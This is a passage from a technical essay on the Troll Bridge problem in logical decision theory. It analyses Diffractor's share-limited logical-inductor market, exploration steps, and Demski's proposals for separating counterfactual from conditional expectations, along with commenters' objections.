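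The argument also has a smaller gap, due to rounding. The algorithm finds prices at which purchases and sales cancel only approximately. Lemma 1 allows for this error, but the claim that the enforcer's trade matches the supertrader's does not. Diffractor judged that the error almost certainly makes no difference.

The assumption that most needs examining is that a round's payoff remains completely uncertain until the market observes a proof of it. Diffractor called this a simplification that should not change much. But a proof of D before the round would rule out a safe crossing in advance, and the assumption excludes such knowledge. An argument that the agent escapes the Löbian proof should not start by assuming that there is no such proof.

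PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, and this answers most of this worry. On an ordinary round where the enforcer is still ahead, the enforcer can keep crossing attractive, because the limit on shares applies whatever PA has proved. The agent then crosses and the payoff is 1, so D is false for that round and PA, being sound, does not prove it.

A proof about some later round, after the enforcer had already lost, would not make the Löbian argument work either. Such a proof might make other traders rich, but by Lemma 1 the supertrader can gain on the enforcer only by winning bets against it. Until the enforcer falls behind, it wins every bet on an ordinary round. This reasoning assumes that what PA proves is true, which PA cannot itself establish, but neither the agent nor the market has to reason this way.

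Soundness does not make the original assumption literally true, because on a round when the agent explores by crossing, D is true and PA can prove it. If the proof arrived before trading closed, the supertrader could bet only on such rounds and win every time. With X at 1,393, about a dozen of these rounds might be enough. So the argument still needs exploration steps that nobody can predict in time to trade on them. PA might also prove facts that link several rounds, such as that one of two past crossings ended in an explosion, before it proves which one did. Such facts change which worlds remain possible, and therefore both scores, but Diffractor did not work out their effect.

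### What the altered market gives up

Diffractor acknowledged that the limit on shares lets some efficient traders exploit the altered market. Suppose the price of a proved sentence on day n is 1 − 1/n. The price approaches 1, but a trader that buys 2ⁿ shares on day n makes a riskless profit of 2ⁿ/n, which grows without bound. The standard market's filter lets such orders through, and they force the price up, but the altered market's filter cuts them down, so the price approaches 1 too slowly to prevent the exploitation. The altered market is therefore not a logical inductor, because a logical inductor must resist exploitation even by efficient traders that ignore the filter.

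Diffractor nevertheless argued that "literally every single theorem" in the original paper can be proved for the altered market. An efficient trader still can't exploit this market if its trades never exceed its worst-case wealth by more than a fixed amount. The original proofs work by describing a trader that would exploit the market if the theorem were false, and nearly all of those traders keep their trades within this limit because they were designed to stay out of debt.

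Diffractor wrote that two of the original results are enough to recover everything outside the paper's final appendix. The first is that no efficient method can keep finding investments with a substantial guaranteed return, and the trader in its proof never has more than one share's worth of unsettled trades. The second is that the market has no lasting bias about sentences whose truth is revealed before the next such sentence comes up, and the trader in its proof stakes a small fraction of its wealth each time. Diffractor also wrote that the traders in the final appendix can be rewritten to move at most one share a day.

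The list omits a trader that Garrabrant and colleagues use to prove that the market learns the frequencies of pseudorandom sequences. This is how the market would learn how often exploration steps occur. But that trader also keeps its daily trades below a fixed size, so the same reasoning covers it.

Two other theorems carry over less directly because they are specifically about logical inductors. The first is that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on finitely many days, and the second is that it remains one after conditioning on an additional sentence. The second cannot hold as written for a market that is not a logical inductor to begin with. Both would need new versions that refer to the weaker guarantee against traders of limited size. Diffractor's post sketches why the old proofs should still work but does not write out the new proofs.

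## Objections and other ways across

Diffractor was the first to criticize the altered market. *Passing Troll Bridge* calls the market "custom-designed and horribly hacky" and predicts that the true solution will somehow work without exploration steps.

### The case against exploration steps

*Musings on Exploration* (2018) gives reasons to get rid of exploration steps. An agent that occasionally tries every action will eventually launch a nuclear arsenal or overwrite its own source code with random bits. Exploration also gives poor estimates of the payoffs of rare actions, because the agent calculates a conditional expectation by dividing by the action's probability. If it crosses with probability 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the price of "the agent crosses and gets 1" shifts the expected payoff from crossing by 0.1. The essay favors an agent that experiments only when it expects the information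 to outweigh any loss from the experiment and sees no irreversible trap.

The essay nevertheless rejects Troll Bridge as an argument against exploration steps, because one can adapt the troll to almost any method of exploring. Some learning algorithms choose at random on a fraction of rounds, so the troll acts on those rounds. Others add a bonus to an action's score for what the agent would learn from it, so the troll acts when the bonus for crossing is large. An agent that starts out too pessimistic can then fail to ever cross. The essay at first exempted Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and takes the action that is best if that hypothesis is true. A commenter objected that this is still randomizing, and the reply conceded that a troll could act whenever crossing was not the agent's top-ranked action.

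The essay concluded that the problem is probably unfair, since the troll takes away the agent's ability to run experiments. This is reasonable for agents that learn only by trial, but it doesn't address the Löbian proof, which stops even an agent with thousands of safe crossings on record.

Dropping exploration would also cause a problem in Diffractor's market. Garrabrant's rich trader keeps the agent taking the 5-dollar bill by betting that the 10 is worthless. Under the limit on shares, a proof that the 10 pays more can no longer overwhelm this trader, and only exploration steps make its false bets lose money. The essay describes a similar failure in AIXI, an idealized learning agent. If AIXI's starting beliefs give enough weight to a universe that punishes any departure from some list of actions with hell, it follows the list forever. The essay proposes that a young agent defer to a human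 when it suspects a trap, which would need a different setup from Diffractor's.

### A pessimistic enforcer

Diffractor claimed success only "if you set up the initial set of traders right". A different set might keep the agent off the bridge just as firmly. Diffractor did not work out that case, but we can do so using the bookkeeping from the original argument.

Suppose the rich trader is a pessimist who sells the conditional contracts that the enforcer buys. It starts selling when the market's expected payoff from crossing rises above 0.49, and is selling as many as it can by the time that payoff reaches 0.495. The market values staying at more than 0.495, so the agent stays on every round when it isn't exploring, and the contracts are void. When the agent explores by crossing, the bridge explodes and the pessimist keeps at least 0.49 per contract. As long as the pessimist remains ahead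 of the other traders, it never loses a bet.

The pessimist is therefore safer than Diffractor's enforcer, which loses money on every explosion. Lemma 1 holds for any enforcer, so the other traders' score is at most 7 minus the pessimist's winnings in the possible world that is best for it. An open contract sold at 0.49 lowers the pessimist's score by 0.51 and the limit on the other traders' score by 0.49, so the gap between the two narrows by 0.02. The others can afford only about 14 open contracts (7/0.49), so the gap narrows by less than 0.3 in total. Under Diffractor's simplifying assumptions, a starting budget of 8 would be enough, even without the gambler's ruin conjecture. The optimist needed 1,393 to bring the simple bound on its risk of failure down to 1 percent.

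When the agent crosses only to explore, the price of "the agent crosses" is about half of epsilon, so the pessimist's formula would need a floor below epsilon for that price.

A trader who undervalues the 10-dollar bill eventually loses its money through exploration, but at the bridge exploration makes money for the pessimist. The altered market therefore lets a trader with enough money decide whether the agent crosses. Diffractor's agent crosses because its designer, who already knew that crossing was a good idea, gave the money to the optimist. This is still a real result, since Demski had argued that the Löbian proof would keep even an optimistic agent from crossing, but it shows only that an agent of this kind can cross.

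### Free money

Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, objected to the limit on shares. He described the approach as reasoning logically "but with some looseness", which happens to block the proof, and complained that the looseness has no independent justification. Tightening the market's connection to logic is "free money", because somebody can profit by buying any proved sentence priced below 1. Yet the tighter market makes a much worse decision at the bridge. A designer who follows the usual standards for good beliefs would therefore remove the looseness that gets the agent across.

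Diffractor's claim that every theorem about logical inductors still holds does not answer this. The proofs of those theorems need only bets of limited size, while the free money goes to traders whose bets grow without limit. Demski conceded that the looseness does little harm, but he considered it pure waste.

How much this matters depends on why exploitability matters. In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop a rival theory of learning, asked why anyone should care about exploitation by traders if the agent's environment offers no such trades. Kosoy was questioning logical induction in general, but the point also defends Diffractor, because nobody at the bridge offers the agent ever larger bets on theorems. Demski agreed that Kosoy had identified a weakness of the approach, but replied that exploitation arguments have been productive because they lead to properties that seem desirable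 on other grounds. The altered market does well by that standard, since it keeps nearly all of those properties.

Demski still found the approach interesting and hoped for a principled reason to keep the connection to logic loose. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* offers one possible reason, reporting that Löb's theorem fails if "provable" is replaced by "at least 95 percent probable". If X and "if X then Y" are both provable, so is Y, but 95 percent confidence in each guarantees only 90 percent confidence in Y. This doesn't help the agent in Demski's probabilistic version of Troll Bridge, because that argument applies Löb's theorem to PA's proofs and uses the agent's beliefs only where the agent is certain of something PA has proved.

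### Is it the real Troll Bridge?

Demski's 2021 post also questions whether the exploration version captures the original problem, and gives two tests. The first is whether the agent fails whatever it believed at the start. An agent that refused to cross only because it thought PA was probably inconsistent would be reasonable, but Troll Bridge is disturbing because agents refuse whether or not they think so. The second test is whether one can make the failure universal and still feel that the agent could simply cross safely.

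An ordinary reinforcement learner does not pass the first test, because an optimistic one keeps crossing. A stronger troll could also blow up any agent that crosses without a record of earlier successes. Every agent would then fail, pessimists because they explore and optimists because they have no evidence. But this version fails the second test, because no agent can do anything about it.

Diffractor's altered market gives the same results as the reinforcement learner. The agent crosses if the market has a rich optimist and stays if it has a rich pessimist, so whether it fails depends on its starting beliefs. Against the strengthened troll, the optimist would buy contracts at 0.51 and lose that amount on each one until it no longer controlled the market. No other set of traders would do better.

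In the standard market, by contrast, if the loophole works as Diffractor suspected, a proof overrides any amount of starting wealth, so refusal does not depend on the prior. The bridge would also hold if the agent crossed on an ordinary round. Both tests are then met, with the same troll and payoffs. So the exploration version is a real Troll Bridge only for agents whose actions follow proofs closely, and for others it is an awkward learning problem. Diffractor got the agent across by making its actions follow proofs less closely. Demski wanted an agent that still follows proofs, giving probability 1 to whatever has been proved and 0 to whatever has been refuted, and crosses anyway.

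### Separating counterfactuals from conditional probabilities

Demski's own proposal keeps the agent's beliefs the same but changes how it uses them to choose. The agents discussed so far evaluate crossing by its conditional expectation, and a proof that crossing leads to an explosion determines that expectation. Demski suggested that the agent instead keep a separate counterfactual expectation of the payoff it would get if it crossed, without calculating it from conditional probabilities.

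He illustrated the idea with an agent that simply has a counterfactual expectation of +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. In the logical version of the problem, let B again be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The Löbian proof depends on showing that if PA proves B, then B is true.

1. Suppose that PA proves B. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10.
2. Its counterfactual expectation is still +10, so it crosses anyway.
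3. The earlier agent could have crossed only if PA had contradicted itself. This one crosses because crossing looks good, so its crossing is no evidence against PA.
4. Nothing now implies that the troll acts, and the argument cannot reach B.

A quick check shows that no other route leads to B. This agent always crosses, and PA can verify that from its code. B is therefore equivalent to the statement that PA is inconsistent, which PA does not prove if it is sound. Without a proof of B, the conditional expectation can also be high. If the agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that PA is inconsistent, the conditional expectation is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. The two expectations would differ only if PA proved B, which never happens.

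Demski used a Dutch book argument to conclude that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones in real cases. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together are sure to lose it money. Roughly, an agent with two different values for the payoff of the same action will trade at both, so a bookmaker can buy from it at the lower value and sell to it at the higher. "Sam" (again presumably Eisenstat), who had favored letting almost any counterfactual beliefs count as rational, eventually accepted the argument. A commenter doubted that such arguments work when the bookmaker is part of the same world as the agent.

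Demski's second reason concerns learning. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a big box alone or take it together with a small box that holds 1 dollar. The big box holds 10 dollars if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take it alone, and is otherwise empty. An agent therefore gets 10 dollars by taking only the big box and 1 dollar by taking both. Suppose an agent believes its choice cannot affect the contents, so that taking both always yields 1 dollar more. As an experiment, it takes the big box alone and finds 10 dollars. It now believes that taking both would have yielded 11. A trader who had bet on the correct figure of 1 loses money, because the market prices the untaken option at 11 and nothing ever corrects that price. A conditional bet would have been called off and the money returned. Demski could not find a way for the correct trader to profit, though he left open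 whether one exists.

### The missing construction

The proposal thus needs counterfactual expectations that update on experience, as conditional bets do, but that a proof alone cannot change. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* states that Demski had not constructed such expectations, and suggests looking for extra axioms or a new kind of conditional contract.

An ordinary conditional contract on crossing is made up of separate shares, and its price collapses when a proof of B appears because one of those shares becomes worthless. Demski imagined a contract that traders could not split into shares. A trader who bet because of the proof would then profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge exploded.

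Demski admitted that this "sounds like a huge hack", much as Diffractor had said of the limit on shares. The two ideas are more alike than the criticism of looseness suggests, because both stop a proof from immediately setting the price that guides the agent. Demski's version better answers the complaint about free money, because the proof alone gives nobody a sure profit on the contract. Diffractor's version has the advantage of an explicit algorithm.

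A later commenter on Demski's post proposed a theory of logical counterfactuals under which an agent was said to cross the bridge and avoid the Dutch book. The theory was not yet fully formalized and had no account of learning.

### Trolls for the new agent

Demski anticipated the objection that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactual expectation differs from its conditional one. He replied that such a troll punishes all agents that don't decide by conditional expectations, while those that do already stay off the bridge. No agent could cross safely, so the problem would fail his second test.

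A commenter found a harder case, in which the troll acts if S, the system that produces the counterfactuals, is inconsistent. Suppose S proves that crossing would yield −10, and the agent crosses anyway. S must also have given crossing a better payoff. S is then inconsistent, so the troll acts and the payoff is −10. If S is strong enough to carry out this reasoning and Löb's theorem applies to it, S proves that crossing would yield −10, and the agent stays even though S is separate from PA.

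Demski answered that the argument needs S to resemble PA, whereas he wanted the rules for counterfactuals to be very weak. But he called the worry serious, because a market that starts without any logic could come to believe something like PA and would then be vulnerable. He thought that even under his own proposal, the wrong distribution of wealth among the traders could lead the agent to refuse to cross. The same dependence on the starting traders limits Diffractor's result. Demski accepted it because he was trying to show that a rational agent may cross, and had no proposal that would make refusing irrational.

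The commenter further argued that if nobody can identify the bad inference in the Löbian argument, a system that learns to make good inferences should learn that argument too. Demski's candidate for the bad inference was the agent's step from a proof that it does not both cross and do well to the conclusion that it would do badly if it crossed. The proven statement is true of any agent that doesn't cross, so it gives little support for the conclusion. That diagnosis seems right, but it leaves open which inferences about untaken actions are good ones, and without an answer the commenter's argument about S still has force.

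The same commenter objected that giving the agent a belief in +10 does not explain how it should arrive at that belief, since it could equally start with −10 and stick to it. Demski replied that a patient agent that does not fear traps would keep testing any lasting disagreement between its two expectations, because the information would be valuable. Its beliefs would then come to match what happens when it crosses. This works in the logical version, where the troll ignores the agent's motives. It helps less against the troll in *Musings on Exploration*, which blows up the bridge when the agent crosses to gain information, and so would do so on every test.

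### Learners that do not respect logic

Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesianism, drops the standard Bayesian assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained that this assumption fails when the environment contains the agent, because an agent has to be more complex than its hypotheses and so cannot fit inside one of them. An infra-Bayesian learner can use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. If one of these partial descriptions is correct, the learner should eventually do at least as well as that hypothesis implies it can.

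Demski argued in his post that such a learner does not respect logic, so it could not solve Troll Bridge in a meaningful way. Kosoy asked for a concrete example in which it would fail for that reason. Demski had none. He said his difficulty was that nobody knew how to pose an interesting Troll Bridge for such an agent, not that the agent would fail. In the obvious translation, the troll punishes exploration, which he thought too unlike the original problem. He found it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian learners would handle the problem well, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept them off the bridge. But this would not explain what is wrong with the Löbian reasoning.

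His expectation seems most likely to hold in the logical version. In the exploration version, a learner that starts out pessimistic sees only explosions, so it gets no evidence against its pessimism. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian form of modal logic, the logic of statements such as "PA proves X", but did not know what the result would be.

Demski's replies to Kosoy also soften his case against Diffractor. He did not want to argue that an agent is defective if it fails to respect logic, and he doubted that he could find a decision problem on which such an agent would do badly. But a very capable learner presumably reasons logically somewhere inside, even if logic is not part of its learning algorithm, and he wanted to know how that reasoning gets the learner past the troll.
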